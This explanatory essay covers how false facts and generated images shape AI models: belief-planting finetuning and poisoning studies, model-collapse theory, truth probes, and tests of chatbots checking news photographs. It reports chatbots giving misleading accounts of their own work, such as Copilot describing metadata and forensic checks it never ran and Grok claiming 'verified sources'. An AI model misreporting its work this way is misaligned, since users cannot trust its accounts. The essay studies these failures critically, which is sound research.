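The researchers first checked whether a model would use a planted fact when not asked about it directly. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models generally applied their planted facts in such tasks, although less reliably when the fact was absurd. The models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean after training only on English documents.

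The researchers then tested whether argument could make the models abandon the planted facts. They told a model that its recent training had contained something false and that it should reason from first principles, or they had a second model dispute the claim over four turns. Most of the believable facts survived, and some models tried to persuade the second model to accept them. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. A reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family switched positions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Absurd facts were easier to dislodge. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text containing it.

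Planted facts were at least as firmly fixed in larger models as in smaller ones. Simply instructing a model to accept a false fact had a shallower effect. The model gave the false answer to ordinary questions but often stopped giving it when challenged.

Models usually began to learn a planted fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. That is far more than the 250 that taught a trigger, which makes sense if the model has to overcome what it already knows. But the two experiments used different models, stages of training and measures, so the difference cannot be attributed to prior knowledge alone.

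Slocum and colleagues found that, for believable false facts, repeated training on a small set of documents worked about as well as a single pass through a large one, so copies can partly take the place of new sources. Variety still mattered, because models that had seen only paraphrases of one account gave the false answer to direct questions but applied it much less in indirect tasks. A caption that 700 websites copy word for word might therefore teach a model little more than to say "Karsa" when someone asks about the photograph. If news stories, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries all retold the error, it could also affect what the model says about Karsa's flood defences.

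The experiment's conditions favoured the falsehood. The planted documents came at the end of training and made up half of the material in that stage, and the researchers planted none that gave the true account. On the web, true and false accounts are mixed throughout. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when accounts conflict, a model tends to favour the more frequent claim or the source that looks more trustworthy. Their own results are better evidence of how hard it is to remove a learned falsehood than of how easily a model would learn one from the web.

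### What a lie test can find

A model that has learned "Karsa, 2023" will give that answer both under pressure and when asked neutrally. It would therefore pass Ren and colleagues' lie test, which checks whether a model's statements match its beliefs, but passing is no evidence that the answer is right.

Examining a model's internal activations does not solve the problem either. A truth probe is a simple classifier that learns from these activations to separate true statements from false ones. When Slocum and colleagues applied such probes to their altered models, the probes mostly classified the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Absurd claims were again the exception.

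Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in a model's middle layers into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while a model was answering. In versions of Qwen3-8B that had been trained on a planted false fact, these words came up for other false facts but not for the planted one. The model was small, and the absence of these words does not prove that it believed the planted fact, but the result agrees with that of the probes.

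Slocum and colleagues did find traces with a more demanding search. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and looked for any linear pattern in its activations that distinguished false statements from true ones. The pattern they found identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five believable ones about earlier events. It may partly reflect the style of the synthetic documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise. They also needed a list of known planted facts to find the pattern, and no one has such a list for errors that a model picked up from the web.

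However, Sutradhar and Roger's study is more worrying about forms of dishonesty other than lying. They trained a model to accept any fact placed in a special field of its prompt. When the original model went along with such a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, but the altered model often presented it as its own knowledge. In one pair of answers, the altered model also cited invented authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. The researchers tested it on facts absent from its training documents, so its only support for them was the prompt.

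A model misstates its evidence when it cites an invented authority or claims to have run a reverse image search that never took place. Comparing the model's beliefs with its statements would miss this, because the model might repeat the claim consistently. Asking for its sources and checking that they exist would catch it.

Planting a fact can also damage a model's judgement beyond that fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and a river they had made up. Standard synthetic document finetuning made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones, while their scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

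### Whether source labels help

A model that cannot tell that a claim is false might still learn which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using made-up names for famous people. Their training data contained definitions, such as "xyz means Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

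The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags but no questions. It absorbed more from those with the reliable tag, although it had been given no explanation of the tags. The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. The model still absorbed definitions with the unreliable tag to some extent. In one test, it absorbed more from definitions with a tag it had not seen before than from those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain.

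In this experiment, a source counts as reliable if its statements help the model predict the rest of its training data. This works when most of the data is correct, but it can fail for historical pictures that are widely mislabelled. An archive that had placed the Berdychiv photograph in the right city would have disagreed with nearly every other page, and so would have looked unreliable.

Signs of authority seem to matter even less in ordinary documents. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their planted documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, fictional ones, or nobody in particular, and found no real difference in what the model believed. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

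The researchers then labelled the documents as false. Some documents began with a statement that the text was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something untrue, and others also listed the false claims. The warnings weakened the model's belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on believable ones. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model cited the disclaimer and classified them as false, but it seems not to have used this ability during training.

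This is discouraging for publishers who correct a picture by adding a note. DW's alt text describing a SalamPix picture as fake may help a model in training less than it helps a reader. The comparison is inexact because a warning in alt text may be half of the caption, while a short warning at the top of a 500-token document is outweighed by the false text below it. None of the experiments here tested captions with warnings.

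One kind of label that did work was an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. After training on conversations that began with this instruction, the model did not treat those facts as true. The researchers suspect that the training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. A developer could use this label only for claims already known to be false, and deleting those would usually be simpler.

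Models also make poor use of warnings in their prompts. Tests of this don't involve training, but they suggest that a label alone may not be enough. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim reversed this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise a topic from two sources and ignore the unreliable one, and none fully succeeded. In one pairing, the unreliable source influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

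*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions after showing them another predictor's choice. Both moved towards that choice even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%, which means the choice must be wrong.

Labels might be more useful for tracing a claim than for judging it. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, put an identifier into every training document and then taught the model to name the document behind an answer. On made-up biographies, the model did this reasonably well even for documents it had not practised citing. A model that answered "Karsa" and named the blogger's page would still be wrong, but it would show more accurately where its answer came from, and a user could check the page and see how weak its evidence is.

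The biographies were much simpler than web data because each fact appeared in exactly one document. The Velm photograph has 1,000 copies, and a model that learned "Karsa" from 700 of them would have no single source to cite. For pictures, the method would also need identifiers that survive copying and reach the dataset.

### From pictures to words

Most of these experiments planted falsehoods in words. A synthetic picture can also teach a model false visual details, such as how high the water rose at Karsa, but whether these would affect the model's text is less clear. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, studied systems that can both write and draw. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them in words. The drawings failed about 6% of the checks and the descriptions 45%. The description of the poster for the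 second Harry Potter film had Harry holding a wand instead of a sword.

The method partly explains the size of that gap. Aerni and colleagues added checks for major inventions they found in the answers, such as characters who do not appear on a poster. Only the descriptions contained such inventions, so only the descriptions failed these added checks. The researchers had also chosen posters because people often see them but rarely describe them in detail.

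A controlled experiment supports the main finding without these problems. The researchers trained two smaller open models to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models reproduced hair colour, eye colour, hairstyle and accessories accurately. But on multiple-choice questions about the same features, they scored barely above the roughly 20% expected from guessing. The training had changed only the language part of each model, so the information was stored there, but the models could barely use it to answer questions in words.

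Training on names and portraits alone is an extreme case, because newspapers and history books describe famous news photographs at length and a model can learn about them from that text. The results are not reassuring about false captions, because "Karsa" is already a word and captioning models learn to write it when they see the photograph. It is less certain whether the same model would mention the man and the child if someone asked about floods in Karsa without showing the picture. Language models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in one test that source tags had no effect when the made-up name came after the real one.

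The results suggest that text-only checks can miss many false details in pictures. A system that had learned from the invented picture of soldiers firing on flood victims might correctly write that no soldiers were in Velm, yet still draw them when asked for an image of the flood. It would be hard to call either answer a lie. If belief is judged by written answers, as in Ren and colleagues' test, ChatGPT-5 might well believe that Harry is holding a wand, even though it draws him with a sword.

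## Experiments and theory on training with generated images

Most researchers who study generated training data have worried more about deterioration than about false beliefs. They train successive generations of AI systems on the output of earlier ones, and in the simplest version, variety gradually disappears. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. At first a model loses the rare cases in the original data (the tails). Later its output bears little resemblance to the original and usually varies much less. The early stage matters most for history, because photographs of a small town's flood are rare compared with photographs of the moon landing.

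### How variety disappears

A single measurement, such as the depth of the water in pictures of floods, is enough to show the effect. Suppose the depths follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². A first model sees M pictures, estimates the mean and variance, and generates M new depths. A second model sees only those, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

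estimated variance = [(x₁ − m)² + … + (x_M − m)²] / M

where m is the average of the sample. Since m comes from the same M values, it fits them a little better than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too low. Its expected value is (1 − 1/M)σ². Every generation repeats the loss, and after n generations

expected variance = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ σ²

With 100 samples per generation and 100 generations, this leaves about 37% of the original variance. With 10,000 samples per generation, it leaves 99%.

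Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still shrinks towards zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. A few runs with very large variances keep the average constant while the variance of the typical run shrinks. After 100 generations of 100 samples, the typical run has about 36% of its original variance with the correction and about 13% without it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise finds that biased estimates speed up collapse, so sample sizes must grow faster from one generation to the next to prevent it.

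In the same theory, the formula of Suresh and colleagues gives an item that occurs once in the original data about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. The chance is 82% for an item that occurs ten times, and an item that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive. A famous photograph with many copies is therefore likely to survive even in this harsh setting, but a picture from a single web page will probably be lost.

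People who publish generated images also tend to choose the best-looking ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) represents this selection by a number λ that multiplies the variance of the published samples. Even with unbiased estimates, the expected variance after n generations is λⁿ times the original. If λ is 0.9, about 35% remains after ten generations, and larger samples don't help. In experiments with generators of faces and handwritten digits, selection kept the images looking good but made variety disappear faster. Without selection, quality fell too, and cross-hatched marks spread over the faces within a few generations.

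### Replacing old data or adding to it

These calculations assume that each generation's output replaces all earlier training data. Alemohammad and colleagues found that keeping a fixed set of real images in every generation slowed the decline, and that adding enough fresh real images each time prevented it. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on generated text, the model degraded only slightly if they kept a random 10% of the original text. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier image experiments, in which a competent first model and enough real images per round kept the process stable.

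Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and kept everything, real and generated, while adding new generated data in each round. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could compare the two cases exactly:

error with replacement = C × n

error with accumulation = C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

C depends on the amount of noise, the number of input variables and the sample size. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations the error is 100C with replacement and 1.63C with accumulation. The error is smaller with accumulation because the data added in round i make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise adds C/i² to the squared error.

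Small language models and a molecule generator behaved much as the theory predicts, but an image model trained on celebrity faces did not. Although accumulation slowed the image model's decline considerably, its error still rose, and its faces lost glasses and other accessories. This is a mild form of the loss that would matter for rare historical pictures.

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject. They describe an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues in which the distance between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues saw this as deterioration, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a model that had avoided collapse, which they define as error that grows without limit. Both descriptions are accurate,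 but keeping error within a limit is a modest achievement. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulation still produces a worse final model than real data alone.

The other part of the dispute concerns the errors in the generated data. In the regression above, each round adds new random errors, which partly cancel. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, assume that generated data differ from reality in a consistent way. With unlimited data, a simple model then has a remaining error of

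error floor = (generated share)² × mismatch

Suppose genuine photographs of a flood show water one metre deep on average, generated pictures show two metres, and one picture in five is generated. A model that learns the average depth will settle on 1.2 metres. Its squared error is 0.04 (0.2² times a mismatch of 1), and adding more pictures in the same proportions won't reduce it. The same was true of the error from the 700 false captions naming Karsa.

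Dohmatob and colleagues report that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that adding data eventually stops reducing the error. At a share of 1%, the error floor in this formula is one ten-thousandth of the mismatch, which many users would never notice.

### Which assumptions fit the web

| Assumption | Where it appears | Fit with the web |
|---|---|---|
| New output replaces all earlier data | Theory of Shumailov and colleagues; Suresh and colleagues | Poor, since most old pages and datasets remain |
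| All earlier data stay in training | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Partial, since links die and developers select |
| Fresh real data arrive in every round | One setting of Alemohammad and colleagues | Good for current events, poor for past ones |
| People publish generated output without selecting it | Suresh and colleagues; Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Poor, since people share images they like |
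| Generated data err in a consistent direction | Dohmatob and colleagues | Probably good, though nobody knows the size of the mismatch |

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that web data will not make future models useless, because real data accumulates and AI companies have already stored large collections of it. They expect models to lose some rare cases but can't say how many. Their conclusion is not independent, since two of them also worked on the accumulation paper, but it is reasonable for a model's general quality. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), a study of image generators, also treats accumulation as the more realistic case.

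Unlike all these loops, the web has many generators. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines this situation and notes that little earlier work had considered its long-term effects. Generators might correct one another's errors, or they might share the same errors because they learn from much the same pictures.

Past events are less well protected than the web as a whole. Photographers take millions of new pictures every day, but nobody can take another photograph of Berdychiv in 1941. Archives may digitise more old prints and families may find a few, but the supply of genuine pictures is nearly fixed, while the supply of generated ones can keep growing. For a single past event, the web therefore resembles the experiment with fixed real data, in which quality and variety declined slowly. Nobody has measured what share of the pictures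 of such events is generated, and the estimate that about a quarter of web pages contain AI text gives little indication of that share.

### Generated pictures in an ordinary dataset

Repeated loops are unnecessary for studying what one round of contamination does. Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, used Stable Diffusion to make pictures for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and substituted them for some of the real ones. As a control, they substituted photographs that a search of Google and Flickr had found for the same categories. The table gives the accuracy of one standard classifier on real test photographs:

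| Share of ImageNet replaced | With generated pictures | With other web photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| 40% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| 80% | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| 100% | 15.7% | 61.3% |

Replacing 80% of the pictures with generated ones lowered accuracy by 10.4 percentage points. In the control, replacing them with other photographs lowered it by 7.4 points, so only about 3 points of the drop are due to the pictures being generated. When Hataya and colleagues added generated pictures to the full ImageNet, accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 75.7%. Here too, generated pictures did far more harm when they replaced photographs than when they were added to them.

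The damage to variety was clearer when the researchers trained an image generator. They measured recall, roughly the share of real pictures that have something similar among the generated ones. A generator trained on only a fifth of ImageNet had a recall of 0.65. Filling in the other four fifths with Stable Diffusion pictures lowered it to 0.49, although all the original real pictures stayed in the training set. Individual images looked more plausible, so someone inspecting them one at a time might have thought the generator had improved.

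Generated pictures also slightly harmed a captioning model. When they replaced 80% of the COCO pictures, the model's score for agreement with human captions fell by 4%. Training on only the remaining 20% lowered the score by just 2%. People wrote the captions, but the generated pictures did not always match them.

Some images in one category were mislabelled in a way that resembles misattribution. "Titi" is the name of a South American monkey, but also of people, plants and places. Stable Diffusion generated a mixture of these, and all of them entered the dataset under the monkey's label. The error came from the word's several meanings, and the study has no comparable example involving events.

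### Genuine pictures with generated text

A model trained on genuine pictures can still degrade if generated text replaces their captions. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes a test with 9,781 real chest X-rays. A vision-language model learned to write medical reports about them, and each later model learned from the same X-rays paired only with its predecessor's reports. By the fourth generation, the model wrote identical reassuring text whether the X-ray showed pneumonia, heart failure or a lung mass.

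Here, the loss of rare cases led to a false statement about a particular patient. Recaptioning could cause similar errors in descriptions of historical photographs if each captioning model learned only from the previous model's captions. Developers do not usually train models that way, and many keep some original text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a large study of text-only models, found that rephrased web text often helped, while textbook-style text generated from scratch often did harm.

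Developers of image generators already try to keep AI-made pictures out of their training data. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the LongCat-Image team says that even a small share of them gives generated images a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. The HunyuanImage 3.0 team removes an entire source when its share of AI images is too high, because detectors miss some of them. Removing a whole source would exclude many fakes but also any genuine photographs in it, as happened when ANP withdrew everything from SalamPix.

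Some filters designed to prevent collapse would work poorly for the historical record. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, reduce collapse by removing the less realistic generated images. Such a filter would probably remove a clumsy generated picture of soldiers firing on flood victims in Velm but keep a realistic one.

### A dose study with unsafe images

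The clearest evidence on how output changes with the amount of contamination concerns another kind of picture. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained a text-to-image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as violence and nudity. They then generated 10,000 images with each version:

| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images in output |
|---|---|
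| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced 20.6% unsafe output in a dataset of about 8 million and 26.2% in a dataset of 1 million. All versions trained for the same number of steps, so the model saw each image in the smaller dataset about eight times as often. To check whether repetition explained the result, the researchers doubled the training time at a fixed share of 0.6%. Unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

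Unsafe images compete with millions of safe images of the same subjects, such as people and streets, whereas the trigger phrase that 250 documents planted in a language model had no such competition. The effect of fakes about a false event therefore probably depends on their share of the pictures of that event. A thousand fakes about Velm would be only about 0.01% of an 8-million-image dataset, but they could outnumber its genuine pictures of Velm.

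Several of the other results don't apply to history. Developers can filter out most nudity automatically, but not pictures of invented massacres. The effect appeared only with prompts that sought unsafe material, which made up nine tenths of the test. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe at every dose. This doesn't mean ordinary questions about history are safe, because a user who asks what happened in Velm could get a bad answer without trying to provoke one.

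The result at 0% may be more relevant. Even after Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the output was unsafe, apparently because the model could combine harmless elements. A model could presumably also draw soldiers in a flooded street on request without having been trained on a fake of that scene, but that doesn't mean it would describe the scene as history.

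### Losing rare events and learning false ones

Measures of variety can miss a false event completely. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 genuine photographs of the Velm flood, and someone adds 250 generated pictures of soldiers firing on the victims. The fakes are realistic and differ in angle, light and weather. Take one visual feature that has variance σ² within each group, and suppose the two group averages are 2σ apart. The fakes are a fifth of the total, so the combined variance is

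σ² + 0.2 × 0.8 × (2σ)² = 1.64σ²

By this measure the dataset has become more varied, even though one picture in five shows a massacre that never took place. The dataset still contains every genuine photograph, so no rare case has disappeared.

Thousands of accurate but nearly identical reconstructions of a real flood could crowd out images of its less typical scenes without adding a false event. The Facebook pictures of concentration camps that Possin collected probably do both kinds of damage, because they invent scenes and repeat the same few hopeful themes.

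Some collapse experiments do produce falsehoods. Shumailov and colleagues gave their language models a passage about medieval church towers to continue, and by the ninth generation the output was about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Schaeffer and colleagues count such invented material as one of their eight kinds of collapse. But these errors arise on their own, so they don't show what a model learns from a consistent set of fakes about one event.

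Testing that would require two vision-language models, identical except that one had trained on varied pictures of an invented event. Researchers would then ask both models, using only text, whether the event took place. The experiments that planted false facts in text suggest that the model trained on the pictures might say yes. The film-poster experiments leave room for doubt, because a model can learn to draw a scene without being able to describe it.

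## Tests of chatbots on news photographs

In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed seven chatbots (Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT) ten photographs by photojournalists from prominent agencies. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that the researchers asked the chatbots whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and what its source was. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

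Only 14 of the 280 answers, or 5%, gave the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5, then the newest ChatGPT model, got all three right just over a quarter of the time. If every chatbot received the same number of queries, GPT-5 produced about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six chatbots combined produced about three.

An answer with the right place and date still failed if it named the wrong photographer. The chatbots did best on places, less well on dates and worst on photographers. Place and date matter most for the historical record, so the 5% understates how much they got right about the events. Ten pictures are also too few to rank the chatbots reliably.

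### Searching for a picture with words

A reverse image search compares a picture's colours, shapes and textures with those of other pictures in an index. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words and searched the web for those words. This worked for Perplexity on only one of ten pictures, a photograph of the October 2024 flood in Valencia. It identified the flood from a Spanish number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water, then searched for photographers who had covered it.

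Grok picked up many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt reading "Venice Beach" and placed the flood in Venice, Italy. An older ChatGPT model, o4-mini-high, placed a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 Morocco earthquake in wartime Ukraine, because a partly collapsed ceiling fits both. The Velm photograph would be difficult for the same reason.

Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025), in *M4FC*, tested how well six AI systems could date and locate pictures from a much larger collection, drawn from the work of 22 fact-checking organisations. For each of 1,353 pictures, they gave the systems the accompanying claim and up to 20 web pages from a reverse image search. The systems scored between 17.3 and 30.3 for dates and between 26.5 and 45.0 for locations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored highest on both.

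These scores fall as the answer gets further from the truth, measured in years for dates and in thousands of kilometres for places, so they are not percentages of correct answers. A natural formula is 100/(1 + distance), which would give 50 to a date one year out and 20 to a date four years out. Because a year and a thousand kilometres are different units, the lower scores for dates don't by themselves prove that dates are harder, although the Tow Center found the same order. The models tested were small or cheap, and newer models have since surpassed them.

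### Real photographs called fake

Every chatbot in the Tow Center test called at least one of the ten genuine photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. Some verdicts changed when the researchers uploaded a screenshot of a picture instead of a downloaded copy. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that "a thorough reverse search" had not found it at any reputable news outlet or agency, although news outlets had published it widely. Search results are weak evidence of whether a picture is real, because a search can miss a published photograph and agency databases also held SalamPix's fakes.

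More recent models also tend to rate claims too harshly. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, asked models to rate 1,000 claims from early 2026, most of them with pictures or videos, on a scale from −1 (unacceptable as presented) to +1 (acceptable). Half the claims were acceptable and half were not. The error is the squared distance from the right rating, so rating a completely false claim as completely true gives an error of 4. Without web search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average error of 1.21 on acceptable claims and only 0.05 on unacceptable ones. Web search reduced its error on acceptable claims to 0.64. Claude Opus 4.6 with web search showed no such bias, with errors of 0.16 on acceptable claims and 0.20 on unacceptable ones.

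A chatbot that tends to doubt photographs is useful when most of the pictures people ask about are dubious, but in an archive of mostly genuine photographs it would wrongly flag many as suspect.

Watermarks can also cause false alarms. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (December 2026) explained that a picture of a US congressman watching football with his father contained an AI watermark because someone had altered parts of it to protect the family's privacy. The scene was real, as it was in the enhanced picture of the pilot in Kuwait.

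### Wrong answers and invented checks

As with the Velm photograph, a wrong answer can still be honest. The Tow Center's examples include failures of both grounding and honesty:

| Answer | Grounding | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Grok places the Valencia flood in Venice | Poor, because a T-shirt is weak evidence of place | No clear failure |
| Most chatbots mistake Pope Leo XIV for an earlier pope | Poor, because the face is wrong | No clear failure |
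| A chatbot calls a download fake and a screenshot of it real | Poor, because the scene is the same | A failure if the chatbot claims to be certain |
| GPT-5 reports a thorough reverse search | Poor, because the picture was easy to find | A failure if it ran no such search |
| Copilot describes a series of forensic checks | None | A clear failure |

The photograph of Pope Leo dates from May 2025, the month of his election. Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican but named Pope Francis or, less often, Benedict XVI, and then used that name to infer the wrong date and photographer. CJR suggests that the models gave the statistically most likely answer because pictures of earlier popes were much more common. That explanation could hold even if every caption in the training data was correct. A model whose training data ended before the election could not have seen Leo labelled as pope.

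Copilot's answer about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar was much worse. The answer described reading the file's camera metadata, although the researchers had uploaded a screenshot with none. It also listed searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, an analysis of the shadows and a check of US copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025.

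Like the invented search for the Velm photograph, this report would have been dishonest even if the place, date and name had been right. A false caption in the training data might explain a wrong city but not an invented search. The company that runs a chatbot can check such a report against its log of the tools the chatbot used. Outsiders usually have to rely on obviously impossible claims, such as a chatbot saying it read metadata from a file that has none.

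### Before and after a fact-check

In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing chatbots on the claims it was investigating. Just before publishing an article, it asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about the claim, and it asked again after publication. In the first five months it listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. One entry in the list can cover several models, and Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the list.

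At least 27 of the 33 earlier entries concern pictures or videos. In 14, a model accepted a fake as real, and in 10 it connected genuine footage with the wrong event. In two more, ChatGPT mistook scenes from a video game and an Egyptian television series for real footage. Only one involves a model calling genuine footage AI-generated.

In the Tow Center's test, chatbots made the opposite mistake of calling genuine pictures fake. This was the only mistake they could make about authenticity, because all the pictures were genuine. Full Fact mostly checks claims that turn out to be false. Neither test shows which mistake is more common in everyday use.

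| Model | Entries before the fact-check | Entries after it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

After Full Fact published its article, every model that had described a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real corrected its answer. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash also corrected their answers about a Green Party campaign video, which they had misidentified as an election victory party. Grok stopped describing an AI-generated picture of a Jewish charity's ambulances on fire as real.

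Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still took a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission to be real. Gemini 3.1 Pro still called footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated and gave May 2026 as the date of a London march held in September 2025. Grok still accepted a fake protest video and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. It stopped wrongly attributing a quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

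The corrections came within days and often cited Full Fact's articles, so they almost certainly resulted from web search and not from new training. Many of the original errors can't have come from false captions in the training data, because they concerned events in 2026 and at least three of the five models date from 2025.

OpenAI and Google objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the pictures. The second point is serious, because a model that can't open a link has to guess from the question. This could explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro described an AI-generated picture of a political rally as the back of a bus and ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale. If the models had not seen the picture, these answers are evidence of dishonesty rather than poor image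 recognition, because the models described it anyway.

Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel that most people don't use. When the company tried the same claims on the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were already online for Gemini to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer errors than the two older Gemini models, which gives some support to the objection about outdated models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still appears in seven of the earlier entries.

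### Single pictures from late 2026

The systematic tests of news pictures stop at models from early 2026. The only evidence from later months is journalists' trials with single pictures, which can show that an error still happens but not how often.

For *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, Novak (2026) asked chatbots in mid-September about a viral picture that was probably AI-generated. Claude listed signs that it was a real photograph, including anatomically consistent hands, although the woman appears to have six fingers. Copilot and ChatGPT gave similar answers. Gemini gave the most careful answer. It found no SynthID watermark, which only Google's tools add, but said the picture might still be AI-generated. A blurred copy was also circulating, so the extra finger may have come from someone enhancing a real photograph, but Novak thinks this is unlikely.

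Ten days later, for *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, Novak (2026) gave four chatbots an altered photograph from a White House dinner that seemed to show Musk balancing cutlery on his finger. Grok repeatedly called it real and reported no sign of manipulation, though Getty's original was easy to find online. ChatGPT and Gemini recognised the fake, and Gemini pointed to a warped fork and spoon. Copilot answered that there was not enough evidence. That answer was honest if Copilot could not search for the original, but it didn't help the user much.

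Gemini's answers were better than one it had given a year earlier. In the earlier case, AFP (2025) found that Gemini and Copilot had labelled a picture of protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as genuine, although someone had made it with Google's Gemini model.

### A girl in Gaza

On 2 August 2025 the AFP photographer Omar al-Qattaa photographed Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When users of X asked Grok about the picture, it answered that the picture showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that many people shared the answer, and that some accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation. Grok eventually acknowledged the error but repeated it the next day.

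When users challenged its answer, Grok replied that it relied on "verified sources". This was misleading, because no reliable source had placed the photograph in Yemen.

AFP then tried Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, and it also placed the photograph in Yemen. Mistral trains Le Chat partly on AFP's articles under an agreement with the agency. The articles used to train the model predated the photograph, so the error is not evidence that good sources don't help.

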